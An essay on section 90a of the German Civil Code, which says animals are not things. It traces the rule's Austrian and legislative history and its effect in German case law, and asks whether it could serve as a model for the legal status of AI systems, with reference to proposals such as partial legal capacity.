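# Germany's "animals are not things" rule as a model for the legal status of AI

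## What section 90a says and where it came from

Section 90a of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB), in force since 1990, states that animals are not things and that other statutes protect them. It also says that the rules on things still apply to animals unless the law provides otherwise. Austria had enacted nearly the same words two years earlier, and several other European countries have since adopted their own versions.

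Section 90a interests lawyers who write about artificial intelligence because it seems to answer whether an AI system must be either a thing or a person in law. A system that concludes contracts or causes accidents without anyone steering it looks odd as a mere thing, but making it a person is a large step. The provision takes animals out of the class of things without making them persons, which suggests an intermediate legal status between the two. Felix Aiwanger, a German legal scholar interviewed for the Max Planck Institute's *Animals in the Law* (2025), sees the old division between things and persons breaking down over animals, genetic engineering and AI.

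### Persons and things

Lawyers usually trace the division between persons and things to Rome, where the jurist Gaius arranged his textbook, around 160 AD, under the headings of persons, things and actions. Kurki (2017), in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, doubts that Gaius meant everything to be either a person or a thing. Gaius's book treats slaves as both, and the headings were probably just a practical way of sorting rules. Giménez-Candela (2025), in *Legal Classifications of Animals*, notes that Roman property law classed oxen, horses, mules and donkeys with slaves and Italian land, as valuable property that could be transferred only by a formal act before witnesses.

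The sharp distinction between persons and things came much later. Hermann Vultejus, a German jurist, seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons. Leibniz then defined the person as the subject of a right and the thing as its object, though he still allowed that someone could bequeath a bridle to a horse.

German civil law uses four terms that descend from this scheme, and the argument about animals and AI depends on keeping them distinct. A *thing* (Sache) is a corporeal object, such as a bicycle. A *legal object* is anything over which persons can hold rights, whether or not it is a thing. A bank's claim to the repayment of a loan is a legal object but not a thing, because it has no physical form. Software on its own is not a thing either. A *legal subject* is an entity that can itself hold rights or bear duties. A newborn child is one, because a human being's legal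 capacity begins "on the completion of birth" under section 1 BGB, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 1. Natural persons, consumers, entrepreneurs*. *Legal personality* is the general status of a legal subject. Limited companies have it as well as human beings, so a company can own the bicycle, owe the loan and go to court.

Under these definitions, the phrase "not a thing" means less than it may seem to. The bank's claim is not a thing either, and nobody concludes that it must be a person. Kurki argues that the most useful meaning of "legal thing" is property, and that even then persons and things do not cover everything, since the law once treated outlaws as neither persons nor anyone's property. A German dog is still a thing in his sense, because people can own it, but section 90a uses the word in the narrower sense of the BGB.

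### The three sentences

*Neither persons nor things* (Bernet Kempers, 2021) translates the first two sentences of section 90a as "Animals are not things. They are protected by special statutes." The third sentence applies the provisions on things to animals "with the necessary modifications, except insofar as otherwise provided". The German text in a current online edition, LexMea's *§ 90a BGB*, is identical to the version that a parliamentary committee approved in 1990.

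That committee, the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag (the federal parliament), gave its reasons for each sentence in *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (1990), printed paper 11/7369. It wanted the section to state that animals are not things so that they would no longer be equated with lifeless objects. It thought a softer wording, under which animals would merely not "count as" things, did not go far enough. Bernet Kempers observes that the section defines animals only negatively, as non-things, and mentions neither life nor the capacity to feel. It therefore contains no test for whether anything else qualifies for the same treatment.

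The special statutes that section 90a refers to are mainly the Animal Protection Act (Tierschutzgesetz), which protects the life and well-being of animals on the ground that humans are responsible for them as fellow creatures. The reference itself imposes no duty. The committee described it as a signal that animals need special protection and that the law also provides this protection outside civil law.

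Most of section 90a's legal effect comes from its last sentence, the analogy clause. For example, section 433 BGB obliges the seller of a thing to hand it over and make the buyer its owner, and obliges the buyer to pay. A dog is not a thing, so the wording of section 433 alone does not cover the sale of a dog, but the analogy clause makes the section apply as if the dog were a thing. The clause does the same for section 929, under which ownership of a movable thing passes when the parties agree on the transfer and the owner hands the thing over, and for section 903, which gives owners the power to deal with what they own and to keep others away from it. The buyer therefore owns the dog much as he would own a bicycle, although these rules apply to the dog only by reference.

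Without the clause, both animals and their keepers would be worse off. In answering a later petition, the Bundestag's Petitions Committee pointed out that if nobody could own or possess an animal, civil law would not protect against someone taking a pet or farm animal, and keepers could not claim damages when someone injured or killed it.

The exception at the end of the clause also matters for the dog. The government's original bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsstellung des Tieres im bürgerlichen Recht* (1989), printed paper 11/5463, gives an example. Section 3 of the Animal Protection Act forbids selling a frail or sick animal that could live on only in incurable pain, unless the buyer is to have it killed painlessly at once. For such a dog the law does "provide otherwise", so the ban takes precedence over the rules on things. A sales contract that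 broke such a ban was already void, but German law treats the contract and the transfer of ownership as separate transactions. The government expected the new provision to make the ban affect the transfer too.

The government explained that the word "thing" in a statute or regulation includes animals in principle, but that a court has to ask each time whether the purpose of the particular rule extends the analogy to them. This was a fairly conservative instruction, because courts could keep using the older case law and commentaries to decide.

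Criminal law caused more trouble, because German courts may not extend an offence by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage, and theft and criminal damage are both offences against things. If a dog was no longer a thing, taking one might no longer count as theft. The Bundestag committee debated the point at length and decided that the ban did not apply. A forbidden analogy extends a rule to a case that no statute covers, but section 90a itself makes the rules on things applicable to animals. The Social Democrats (SPD), then in opposition, thought that problems might still arise in individual cases, and gave this as one reason for voting against the section.

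### The Austrian model

The formula began as a motion in the Austrian parliament on 25 November 1987. Fischer and Horvath (1987), in *Bundesgesetz betreffend die Rechtsstellung von Tieren*, complained that the Austrian civil code (Allgemeines bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or ABGB) did not distinguish between a dog and a brick. The code defined a thing as everything that is distinct from a person and serves human use. This is much broader than the German definition, and it makes the Austrian denial more striking, because animals are left, on paper, neither persons nor things. In the German civil code (BGB), they join claims and patents among the legal objects that were never things.

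The two deputies wanted only to make clear that owners may not treat animals just as they please and must observe the rules made in the animals' interest. They drafted a rule that animals do not belong among things and stand "under the special protection of the laws". The justice committee gave the rule its own paragraph, section 285a, shortened the text to the form that Germany later borrowed, and adopted the motion unanimously, according to the Nationalrat's *Bericht des Justizausschusses* (1988). The lower house passed it on 10 March 1988. Five days later a committee of the upper house recommended, in the Bundesrat's *Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (1988), that the chamber raise no objection. The rule took effect on 1 July 1988, and JUSLINE's *§ 285a ABGB* still had the same text in January 2026.

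Within months, two deputies asked the justice minister about the new section. He replied in the Bundesministerium für Justiz's *Anfragebeantwortung* (1988) that the property rules of civil law no longer covered animals, but that animals could still have an owner and a monetary value, and that taking someone else's animal for gain was still theft. He reasoned that Parliament could hardly have wanted to improve the protection of animals in civil law and weaken it in criminal law by the same act. The Austrian Supreme Court, the OGH (1998), later held that the rules on things, not those on persons, still apply to animals.

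### The German act of 1990

The German cabinet took up the idea on 28 June 1989. Garbe (1989) wrote in *Tiere als Mitgeschöpfe oder als Sache*, a parliamentary question from the Green group, that the cabinet was following the Austrian rule and a demand from the German Animal Welfare Federation. Garbe asked the government, among other things, whether cages for laying hens and fur animals were compatible with treating animals as fellow creatures.

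The government's draft did not contain the sentence for which section 90a is known, "Animals are not things." The draft, numbered section 103a, said that animals stand under the special protection of the laws and that the rules on things apply to them unless otherwise provided. It only implied that animals are not things, by using separate headings for "Things" and "Animals". The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wanted to delete the phrase about special protection. It thought the phrase had no regulatory content, and it objected that the code would appear to give animals special protection and human beings only ordinary protection. The government refused, answering that without the phrase the provision would only equate animals with things in a limited way, and the idea behind the bill would be lost.

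The legal affairs committee sided partly with each. It too thought the phrase about special protection overemphatic, but it wanted the law to state openly that animals are not things. It took its wording largely from Austria, where the committee had dropped the same phrase two years before. The German committee also added a word that was in neither the Austrian text nor the German government's draft. The rules on things were now to apply *entsprechend* (correspondingly), which makes the last sentence an analogy clause.

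The stated aim of the Bundestag bill was to stop formally equating animals with things, so that civil law would reflect the view of the animal as a fellow creature that feels pain. Legal writers had for some time called the animal a thing of a very special kind, and the government presented its draft as a result of that discussion. An addition to section 903 BGB restates owners' duty to observe the animal protection rules, and companion provisions changed specific legal outcomes concerning vets' bills and seizure for debt.

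The papers make equally clear that animals were to remain legal objects that people can own and trade. The government described this in two ways that seem to conflict. In one passage it called the draft a departure from the traditional scheme of rights-holders and legal objects, since the animal would now be equal to a legal object only by reference to the rules for things. A page later it confirmed that in civil law the animal "is still" a legal object. I would have said the second statement fits the text better, but the first is also literally true. Animals are treated as legal objects only because of the reference, which leaves their legal position unchanged.

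The Greens also put an alternative to the committee. They argued that a genuine improvement required recognising animals as legal subjects, with human trustees to exercise their rights and a right for animal welfare organisations to sue. They wanted a new title for this in the first division of the BGB, which covers persons. The majority left animals in the second division and only renamed it "Things. Animals". Anyone who reads section 90a as a first step towards legal personality has to account for the majority's decision not to adopt the Greens' proposal.

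The governing coalition approved the bill in committee, where the SPD voted against it and the Greens voted against section 90a but abstained on the bill as a whole. The act is dated 20 August 1990 and came into force on 1 September.

### Other codes

Switzerland came next. Its parliament adopted Article 641a of the Swiss civil code on 4 October 2002, and the article took effect in April 2003. *Das Tier* (2004), an article in the Swiss law magazine *plädoyer*, describes the law as now having three categories, persons, animals and things, instead of only persons and things. The Czech Republic included a similar rule in its new civil code of 2012. Bernet Kempers dates the French provision to 2015 and the Dutch one to 2016. Belgium adopted its version in 2020, with effect from September 2021.

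Some later texts depart from the German wording. The Dutch article also says that animals are not things and applies the rules on things to them, but it adds limits drawn from unwritten law and public morality. The French article describes animals as living beings gifted with sentience, without denying that they are things, and applies the rules on goods to them, subject to the laws that protect them. Belgium went furthest in structure. Its code separates animals from objects and both from persons, and the preparatory papers describe animals as a third category, but people can still own them. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court expressly held that the legislature had not meant to take animals outside property law, and that if it had, it would have recognised them as subjects of law.

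Aiwanger finds it surprising that the formula spread so widely "despite its incongruous content". Its spread is evidence that legislatures found it acceptable, which is easier to explain when a rule leaves ownership and trade intact, but it is weak evidence that the rule works. The German papers are good evidence of what the majority wanted and how it drafted the provision. No German court had yet applied the section, and the papers contain only conflicting forecasts of its effect. The coalition expected the new wording to sharpen public awareness of animals as fellow creatures, while the SPD expected it not to, because the section says animals are not things and then immediately applies the rules on things to them.

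## What the rule has changed in German law

The 1990 act's other provisions, on damages, ownership and debt enforcement, account for most of the changes in how German law treats animals.

### The companion provisions

The most important change concerns vets' bills. Under section 249 BGB, someone who damages a thing owes its owner the cost of repair. Section 251(2) lets them pay the thing's value instead if the repair would be disproportionately expensive, so the owner of a 200-euro bicycle will not normally recover 900 euros for mending it. In 1990 the legislature added that the cost of treating an injured animal is not disproportionate merely because it considerably exceeds the animal's value.

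The addition to section 903, which requires animal owners to observe the animal protection rules, achieves less. The law already limited what owners could do with their property, and the Animal Protection Act was one of those limits. Obergfell's *Tiere als Mitgeschöpfe im Zivilrecht* (2016) calls the new sentence legally self-evident, and the commentator Berger calls it a banality. The Act has effects in civil law even without section 903. An owner can normally give up a thing and leave it for anyone to take. But the Act forbids people to abandon pets, and section 134 BGB makes a declaration void if it breaks a statutory ban. Obergfell therefore concludes that someone who leaves a dog at a motorway car park still owns it, though other writers dispute this.

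The other two changes are in the Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung, ZPO). Section 765a allows a court to stop enforcement against a debtor in cases of hardship. If the measure affects an animal, the court must now take into account that humans are responsible for it. The second change bars creditors from seizing animals that a debtor keeps at home and not for profit, though they can still seize animals kept for income. This provision was originally section 811c. *Animal Rights Law* (Aiwanger 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives its present number as section 811(1) no. 8.

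All four provisions mention animals expressly. They would work in the same way if the code still classed animals as things.

### A vet's bill

*Schadensersatz bei Verletzung eines Tieres* (2015), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), clarified how far the rule on vets' bills reaches. In April 2013 a woman was walking her family's Jack Russell cross past a garden when a wolfhound jumped the fence and badly injured it. Treatment cost €4,177.59. The insurer of the wolfhound's owner paid half, and the woman's husband sued for the rest.

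The regional court in Oldenburg considered 3,000 euros the most that could be proportionate. It based this limit on the roughly 1,000 euros a year that a dog costs to keep in the area, reasoning that the sensible owner of "an averagely gifted and likeable dog" would spend three times as much on treatment. It did not work out the dog's market value, because such dogs sell for too little for the figure to be useful. The BGH let the limit stand but warned other courts against applying the factor of three mechanically. It also removed a 20 per cent deduction that the lower courts had made for the danger posed by the smaller dog, so the husband got the full 3,000 euros.

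The court also held that when treating an injured animal costs too much, the owner can still recover whatever part of the cost is proportionate, whereas the owner of a damaged thing that costs too much to repair normally gets only its value. The court relied on the government's reasons for the 1990 draft law, in which the government rejected any cap at the animal's market value.

The court's reasoning uses section 90a twice. The section's analogy clause makes the injury to the dog an injury to property, and the court treated the extra sentence in section 251(2) as a case in which the law "provides otherwise". But the result would have been the same without section 90a. The dog would have been a thing, so the rules on damage to property would have applied directly, and the sum would still have depended on section 251(2), including its sentence about animals.

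That sentence covers only treatment. For the loss of a horse, the BGH (2021) started from the general rules on lost or destroyed things, which give the owner the price of an equivalent.

### A claim for shock

Owners have had less success claiming for their own suffering. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice awarded nothing for shock to the owner of a dog that had died after a tractor ran over it. In the version of the case that Aiwanger adapted for students, the owner sees the accident on a field path, a vet has to put the dog down, and she develops a severe depressive episode that needs long-term medication. Obergfell reports that German courts compensate shock only when a close relative of the claimant is killed or badly injured. The court held that the death of a pet, however hard the owner takes it, is one of the general risks of life.

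Here too, the result followed from the case law on shock under section 823 BGB, the general provision on tort, and not from section 90a. Section 90a says that animals are not things, but it does not give dogs the status of relatives. In 2011 a Wiesbaden court, quoted by Bernet Kempers, acknowledged section 90a but added that it does not make animals equal to humans. Aiwanger points out that the legislature expressly ruled out compensation of this kind in the 1990 reform, but he thinks that the constitution, which has protected animals since 2002, now requires a different answer.

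A comparison with France suggests that an animal's legal status has little influence on whether its owner can recover damages for emotional loss. France's Court of Cassation allowed such damages over a horse in 1962, more than fifty years before France changed its civil code, while the German court refused them 22 years after Germany had changed its own. Bernet Kempers attributes the difference mainly to the two countries' general attitudes to non-material loss, which French law has always compensated more readily.

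### A dog after separation

The case that section 90a most plausibly decided was a dispute between a divorced couple over a dog, heard by the local court in Bad Mergentheim in 1996. The dog had stayed with the wife, and the husband wanted to see it. The rules on household goods, which apply to pets through the analogy clause, settle which spouse gets an item but include no right to visit it. The court consulted reports by animal psychologists and observed the dog at the hearing. According to the passage that Aiwanger quotes, the dog went straight to the husband, let him take it onto his lap and licked his face several times. Citing section 90a, the court held that the spouses could not treat a fellow creature however they pleased, and it gave the husband time with the dog.

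No provision on animals required that decision, so section 90a had some influence on it. But the idea behind the decision, that an animal is a fellow creature, appears in the Animal Protection Act, not in the wording of section 90a.

Higher courts, however, did not accept a right to visit pets. In 2003 the Higher Regional Court in Bamberg held that the law gives no basis for such visits and that judges may not create one. In 2014 the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart considered a dispute between separated spouses over a Maltese called Babsi. The court noted that Babsi had wagged her tail at the wife and stayed on her lap, but held that fairness under section 1361a BGB, which governs household goods during separation, was mainly about giving both spouses a sensible share. Obergfell concluded in 2016 that the settled case law protects the human co-owner, not the animal.

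Aiwanger, by contrast, takes section 90a to require courts to consider the animal's own interest when they decide what is fair between the spouses. He refers to a December 2016 decision of the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg, which came after Obergfell's article. If he is right, the section matters more in disputes between spouses than in the law of damages. But the provisions on household goods already require courts to decide fairly, and a court could consider the dog's welfare as part of fairness even if the dog were a thing.

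### A pet as baggage

German courts also apply international law to pets. International flights fall under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on airline liability, which the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted in October 2025 in the Iberia case (C-218/24). The court's press release, *Air carrier liability* (2025), describes the facts. In October 2019, a dog due to fly from Buenos Aires to Barcelona escaped while staff were taking it to the plane, and nobody could recover it. Its owner claimed 5,000 euros for non-material damage. Iberia accepted liability, but only up to the limit for checked baggage, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft puts at about 1,600 euros.

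The court agreed with the airline. It accepted that "baggage" ordinarily refers to objects, but reasoned that, apart from cargo, the Convention covers only persons and baggage. "Persons" means passengers, and a dog cannot be a passenger, so it counts as baggage. The limit therefore applies unless the passenger has made a special declaration of interest at check-in, which the airline must approve and may charge for. The EU's commitment to animal welfare does not change this, as long as airlines respect welfare requirements during transport.

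In *Sentient Companions Classified As Baggage* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Marine Lercier objects that the court conceded the ordinary meaning of "baggage" but drew no conclusion from it. She would have left pets outside the baggage rules so that national courts could compensate owners for their grief under their own law. She lists section 90a among the national laws that are hard to reconcile with the ruling.

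The ruling interprets the Convention and does not change section 90a, but German courts must follow it when they apply the Convention. The owner of a dog lost on a flight to Frankfurt would therefore face the same limit. The court's method also matters to anyone who hopes that "not a thing" will lead to an intermediate status. The Convention has no category for animals, so after deciding that a dog was not a passenger, the court treated it as baggage.

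### Symbol or rule

German commentators have been scathing about section 90a. According to Obergfell, Baur and Stürner call it a rule without content, Ellenberger calls it "sentimental declamation", Medicus calls it conceptual cosmetics, and Mansel calls it symbolic legislation with no legal function. Their complaint is close to the one the SPD made in 1990. The rulings on the vet's bill and on shock support their criticism.

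Obergfell accepts much of this, but considers the case-by-case check in the analogy clause binding on courts. For example, a boarding kennel's contract with a dog owner counts as a safekeeping contract under section 688 BGB. Like someone storing a bicycle, the kennel has to provide space and guard what it holds, but it must also feed the dog, and a court in Schleswig held in 2000 that the duty extends to treatment if the animal falls ill. Obergfell would also require suitable housing, relying on section 90a together with the constitution, so a kennel that shut a dog in a narrow run for weeks without exercise would break the contract.

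A critic could answer that what safekeeping requires always depends on what the customer hands over, so someone who stores orchids has to water them. The critic could make the same point about sales law. The Federal Court of Justice does not treat a horse as defective for departing from the physiological norm if comparable horses often do so too, even where buyers would pay less for it. The court stresses that a horse is a living being, but it applies the ordinary sales-law test of what buyers can usually expect of goods of that kind.

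The section also does not bring animals under rules made for people. The BGH (2025) confirmed that contracts with vets fall outside the BGB's provisions on medical treatment, because only a human being can be a patient. Courts can still borrow from human medical law without changing the animal's status. Obergfell notes a 2016 ruling that followed the law on doctors in shifting the burden of proof onto a vet.

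Bernet Kempers offers a broader defence, arguing that provisions like section 90a allow the duties that public law imposes on owners to influence private disputes about damages, divorce or debt, so that decisions in these fields become more consistent with the rest of the law. She concedes that the provisions seem to have had no substantial influence in family law, because many of the judgments she examined came before them, and suggests that the new status made explicit a trend that was already under way. This chronology fits her French and Belgian cases, but the German family cases she discusses all date from after 1990, so section 90a could have influenced them.

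### Article 20a of the Basic Law

Some defenders value section 90a for what it might lead to. Lorz called it a turning point in 1990, and in 1996 Steding thought it could open the way to new rules on the sale and transport of animals. The main reform that followed came in 2002, when an amendment added the words "and the animals" to Article 20a of the Basic Law, the German constitution, and made animal protection an objective of the state. Hamann explains in *Die tierliche Person* that this objective binds the legislature, the authorities and the courts, which must take it into account wherever the law leaves them room to decide.

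Bernet Kempers treats section 90a and the amendment as parts of one change in the law's approach to animals. That is plausible, but the fact that section 90a came first does not show that it helped bring about the amendment. The official reasons Hamann cites refer to the morally responsible treatment of animals and to strengthening the protection that ordinary statutes already gave them. She takes those statutes to mean mainly the Animal Protection Act.

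Since the amendment, courts can read the constitutional aim into the rules on things when they apply them "correspondingly" to animals under section 90a. Obergfell sees the clearest sign of this in the Jack Russell judgment, where the court cited Article 20a and the Animal Protection Act to explain why a purely economic view of the damage was wrong. But as of 2016 she knew of no change to civil law that the amendment had prompted, and Hamann wrote that year that it had not noticeably improved animal protection.

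Obergfell proposed a new category between legal subjects and legal objects. Animals would have elementary rights to life and to freedom from suffering, but no duties. Statutes could restrict these rights, and farming could continue. She would hardly have needed to propose a new category if section 90a had already created an intermediate status.

### What the cases can show

Court decisions are good evidence of what owners recover and which provisions judges rely on, but they cannot isolate the effect of section 90a. Its companion provisions came into force on the same day, when the Animal Protection Act already applied, and since 2002 courts have also been able to cite Article 20a. A judge who mentions section 90a may also be using it to support a result he would have reached anyway.

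Other countries provide only limited evidence of what the rule does by itself. Aiwanger counts 18 states whose civil codes distinguish animals from things in this way, and says that they typically adjusted other parts of private law at the same time. The Netherlands is a better test because its legislature made no other change to the status of animals in private law. Bernet Kempers found that Dutch courts limit damages for a dead pet to its market value and direct costs such as cremation.

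## How legal scholars have used the rule in arguments about AI

None of eight works on the legal status of robots, software agents or AI that appeared between 2014 and 2026 builds its argument on section 90a, though eight works are too few to show that nobody does. Four of them deal with German civil law in detail. They discuss the unborn child, the partnership and the company in formation, but not animals, as precedents for a status between thing and person.

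*Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hawighorst 2026), a 386-page book on when the law might recognise AI systems as electronic persons, could change the count. The publisher's short summary does not mention section 90a, but that is weak evidence that a book of this length leaves it out. Aiwanger's remark about AI and the old division between persons and things does not recommend section 90a as a model.

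Some writers on AI refer to another country's version of the rule or compare robots with animals in general. Others leave animals aside and propose a different halfway status. Anyone arguing from section 90a would have to show that it works better than these alternatives.

### Social robots and the Dutch rule

Van den Hoven van Genderen (2017) comes closest to using the rule directly, in *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?*. He restates the Dutch version without citing an article of the code. He then asks, but does not answer, whether the same regime should apply to certain social robots, and mentions robot pets, companion robots and sex robots.

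He draws on animal law mainly for the duties it places on people. In his account, animals have no legal personality, but the law does not accept their abuse or neglect. Similar rules for companion robots would limit what owners may do to them, but would not settle who has to pay when a care robot orders groceries. Most of his article concerns robots that act in this way. He considers giving them a new form of legal personality, depending on how autonomous they are and whether society needs them to have that status. He would probably also require certification before a robot could perform legal acts. Until the law grants such personality, he attributes every legal effect to the person or company that decided to use the system.

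Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reaches a similar idea without using the rule. He notes that the law mostly treats animals as property but requires people to treat them humanely. He suggests that laws against the wanton destruction of social robots might work like laws against cruelty to animals, and would protect human sensibilities, not the robot's welfare.

A robot law that protected the feelings of onlookers would copy the form of Germany's animal rules without the reason for them, which is the animal's own capacity to suffer. Chesterman holds that machines do not suffer and only simulate a response. He thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

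### The European Parliament's texts

Animals also came up at the start of the European Parliament's work on robots. On 31 May 2016 its legal affairs committee had a draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament. According to the passage that van den Hoven van Genderen quotes, Delvaux asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category with its own rules on rights, duties and liability.

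Delvaux listed animals separately from objects, as the German and Dutch codes do. But she also treated "animal" as an existing legal category that a robot could fit into, whereas those codes mostly apply the rules on things to animals. A robot classed with animals would therefore have had a legal status close to that of the objects on her list.

The European Parliament chose a new category in its resolution of 16 February 2017, which asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a specific legal status for robots. At least the most sophisticated ones could become electronic persons, responsible for making good the damage they cause. As Schirmer quotes it in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, the Parliament also had in mind robots that "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently". The passages that Schirmer and Chesterman cite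 do not compare robots with animals.

Three years later, the Parliament also dropped the idea of an electronic person. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports that in its 2020 resolution the Parliament saw no current need to give new digital technologies legal personality. In her account, the main objection was practical, since whoever bears civil liability needs assets to pay with. The Parliament instead proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault, and applying a rebuttable presumption of fault to operators of other systems. Mocanu warns against treating this as final, because in its 2017 text the Parliament had raised electronic personhood only as a long-run possibility.

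### A category without a name

Mocanu also observes that many European legal systems now exclude animals from the category of things, but that none of this legislation names a new category for them. Scholars have suggested categories such as the "nonpersonal subject of law", an entity that would hold limited rights. Animals would hold a single right, to have their interests weighed whenever a legal decision affects them. Legislatures have instead continued to treat animals much like goods.

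She uses this as evidence that the division into persons and things is incoherent, and does not offer the rule as a solution. She describes the "status question" as a choice between treating AI systems as sophisticated things, treating them as persons, and creating a category for them. A provision stating that AI systems are not things would rule out the first option in name, but would not decide between the other two.

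In *Deconstructing Thinghood = Constructing Personhood?*, Dieudonné (2026) finds that Switzerland's reform took animals out of the class of things without making them persons. She is less sure what status they now have. In her conclusion she describes a new intermediate category, but in her analysis she finds only an ambiguous position between things and persons, not a fully developed third category.

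In 1999, after seven years of preparation, the Swiss National Council dropped a first draft of the reform by 15 votes, and it refused by six votes to reconsider. Dieudonné thinks the fear that raising the status of animals would lower that of human beings played a large part in this. The reform passed only once its supporters agreed that animals were neither legal persons nor holders of rights. A similar worry about machines lies behind the main German proposal for a halfway status.

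### Partial legal capacity

German law already has subjects that hold some rights and not others, a status lawyers call partial legal capacity (Teilrechtsfähigkeit). Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, gives the unborn child as an example. A child conceived but not yet born can inherit under section 1923(2) BGB, and tort law protects it against injury, but it does not yet have general legal capacity. The Federal Court of Justice has also recognised limited capacity in civil law partnerships and associations of apartment owners. Mocanu dates the definition of partial legal capacity to the 1930s and notes that a distorted version was used to strip Jews of their rights.

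Gruber discusses a 2009 Federal Court of Justice decision about a woman who had offered a necklace on eBay as "Cartier Art" through her husband's account. The court held that the husband could be liable as if he had acted himself, because he had not kept his login data safe. Gruber reads this as treating the account as an extension of the husband's legal person. He thinks that approach fails for software agents that conclude contracts in ways their users can neither predict nor control, because such agents are too independent to be part of someone else.

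Gruber would let an AI agent make binding declarations on the user's behalf, under the rules on representation in sections 164 and following of the BGB. If necessary, the agent could also own property, so that creditors had something to claim against, but it would have no basic rights. Gruber does not use the animal rule in this argument, though he almost certainly knew it, since he had published a book in 2006 on the legal protection of non-human life, including animal protection law.

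Schirmer developed the idea in response to the proposal for an electronic person. He accepts that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps and that legal personality could close many of them, but he thinks it would lead into what he calls the "humanization trap". He argues that personality in Western legal systems is primarily moral and brings a presumption that a person can hold any given right. If a trading algorithm became a person, lawmakers would have to justify withholding worker protection or constitutional rights from it.

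Under partial legal capacity, an AI system starts with no rights or duties, and anyone who wants to add one must show that the system's function requires it. Schirmer's precedent is the company in formation, which can buy goods and hire staff before registration as far as its formation requires, but cannot do anything for which the law demands registration. He argues that autonomous systems are, for now, "sophisticated servants". A self-driving car drives to take its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades on the account of whoever deploys it. In his view, they should be legal subjects only as far as that role requires, for example when contracts are made. He claims only that this approach gains time, not that it is the best solution.

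There is some evidence for the trap. As van den Hoven van Genderen notes, the United States has extended some constitutional guarantees to companies, so an entity can gain further rights once it counts as a person. But German law has long treated companies as legal persons, and it takes no long explanation to show that a company cannot marry. The presumption that Schirmer fears seems weaker for entities that are plainly not human, though people might find it harder to see a robot with a face and a voice that way.

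Schirmer's precedents, the unborn child and the company in formation, fit AI imperfectly because, as Mocanu points out, both are in a transitional state. The law recognises them early because the child will normally be born and the company registered, and both will then have full legal capacity. An AI system is not in transition to full capacity, and if it were, it would end up with the full personality that Schirmer wants to avoid. Gruber's examples, partnerships and owners' associations, fit better because they are permanent. But people stand behind them, as Chesterman says of companies, and these bodies' decisions can be traced to human beings in a way that an AI system's may not be.

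Partial legal capacity, Schirmer's approach, also differs in kind from section 90a. Under section 90a, the rules on things apply to animals except where other statutes say otherwise, so a dog remains a legal object. Schirmer starts with no legal capacity and adds specific capacities, which makes a trading algorithm a legal subject for certain purposes. Anyone who wants an AI system to be a legal party needs his approach or a similar one, because section 90a does not make animals parties.

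### Auer's reply to Teubner

Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist whose work Gruber draws on, has defended the most ambitious version of partial legal capacity for software. Forster and Rieder (2021) set out his test in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*. A system must act with a purpose, communicate with its surroundings and decide under uncertainty. The third condition is decisive because even simple automated machines can meet the first two. A system decides under uncertainty if its developer can neither reconstruct why it chose one option over another nor predict what it will choose next time. Teubner argues that the law should grant such a system partial capacity to deal with the risk that its autonomy creates.

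Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, considers legal capacity for software agents neither necessary nor suitable. She first argues that even if algorithms communicate, it does not follow that they must hold rights, because the same reasoning would give rights to ecosystems and to communities of plants and animals. She adds that she would sooner grant legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats than to algorithms.

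She also rejects Teubner's use of the word autonomy. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, such as making a binding promise. An unpredictable decision is only a technical risk like those in construction and road traffic.

Auer's most detailed objection concerns contracts. Teubner wants to apply the rules on representation to software agents by analogy, so that an agent makes declarations in its user's name. Auer replies that a representative makes his own declaration and is aware of doing so. She argues that software lacks this awareness and that the analogy cannot supply it, because the analogy holds only if the software is already aware.

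The purpose of the rules does not fit programs either. A human representative who exceeds his authority may have to pay, which gives him a reason to stay within it, but a program has no such reason. Auer thinks it would be simpler to program it from the start to stay within its authority. This suggestion is weaker than the rest of her case, because a system that learns its behaviour may exceed its limits despite its developer's efforts. That is the situation that worries Teubner, though his proposal does not help with deterrence either.

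Teubner describes a gap in liability for damage caused by AI systems and considers it hard to bear. Auer answers that compensation is the exception in private law and that most losses stay with whoever suffers them, so an uncompensated loss does not by itself show that the law needs a new legal subject. She would rely on the duty of care that people owe when they program and use AI systems, and she expects courts and scholars to develop stricter standards and rules of proof as the systems become more complex.

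Auer's objections to the analogy with representation also apply to Gruber, and to Schirmer as far as he relies on that analogy. Biaggini and Fiocchi Malaspina (2026), in *Rechtsgeschichte und künstliche Intelligenz*, discuss a model that avoids these objections. In Rome a master could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to run a business with. The slave still had no legal personality, but creditors could claim against the fund. On this model an autonomous taxi could have its own fund to compensate injured people, and nobody would have to treat the taxi as a person or find an individual at fault. Biaggini and Fiocchi Malaspina also consider a narrow, functional personality for some highly autonomous systems, such as social robots that deal with vulnerable people. Although they work in Zurich, where the civil code has its own animal rule, they take their model from the Roman law of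 slavery.

The digital *peculium* leaves several questions open, as its proponents admit. These include how large the fund should be, whether the manufacturer, the owner or the operator pays into it, and how to keep them from using it to limit their own responsibility. Legal argument can show whether a proposed status is coherent, as Auer does when she tests Teubner's analogy against what representation presupposes, but whether the status would work depends on insurance, enforcement and the behaviour of companies. The proposed statuses for AI also have no record comparable to Section 90a's more than three decades of cases about dogs and horses.

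### Objections to the comparison with animals

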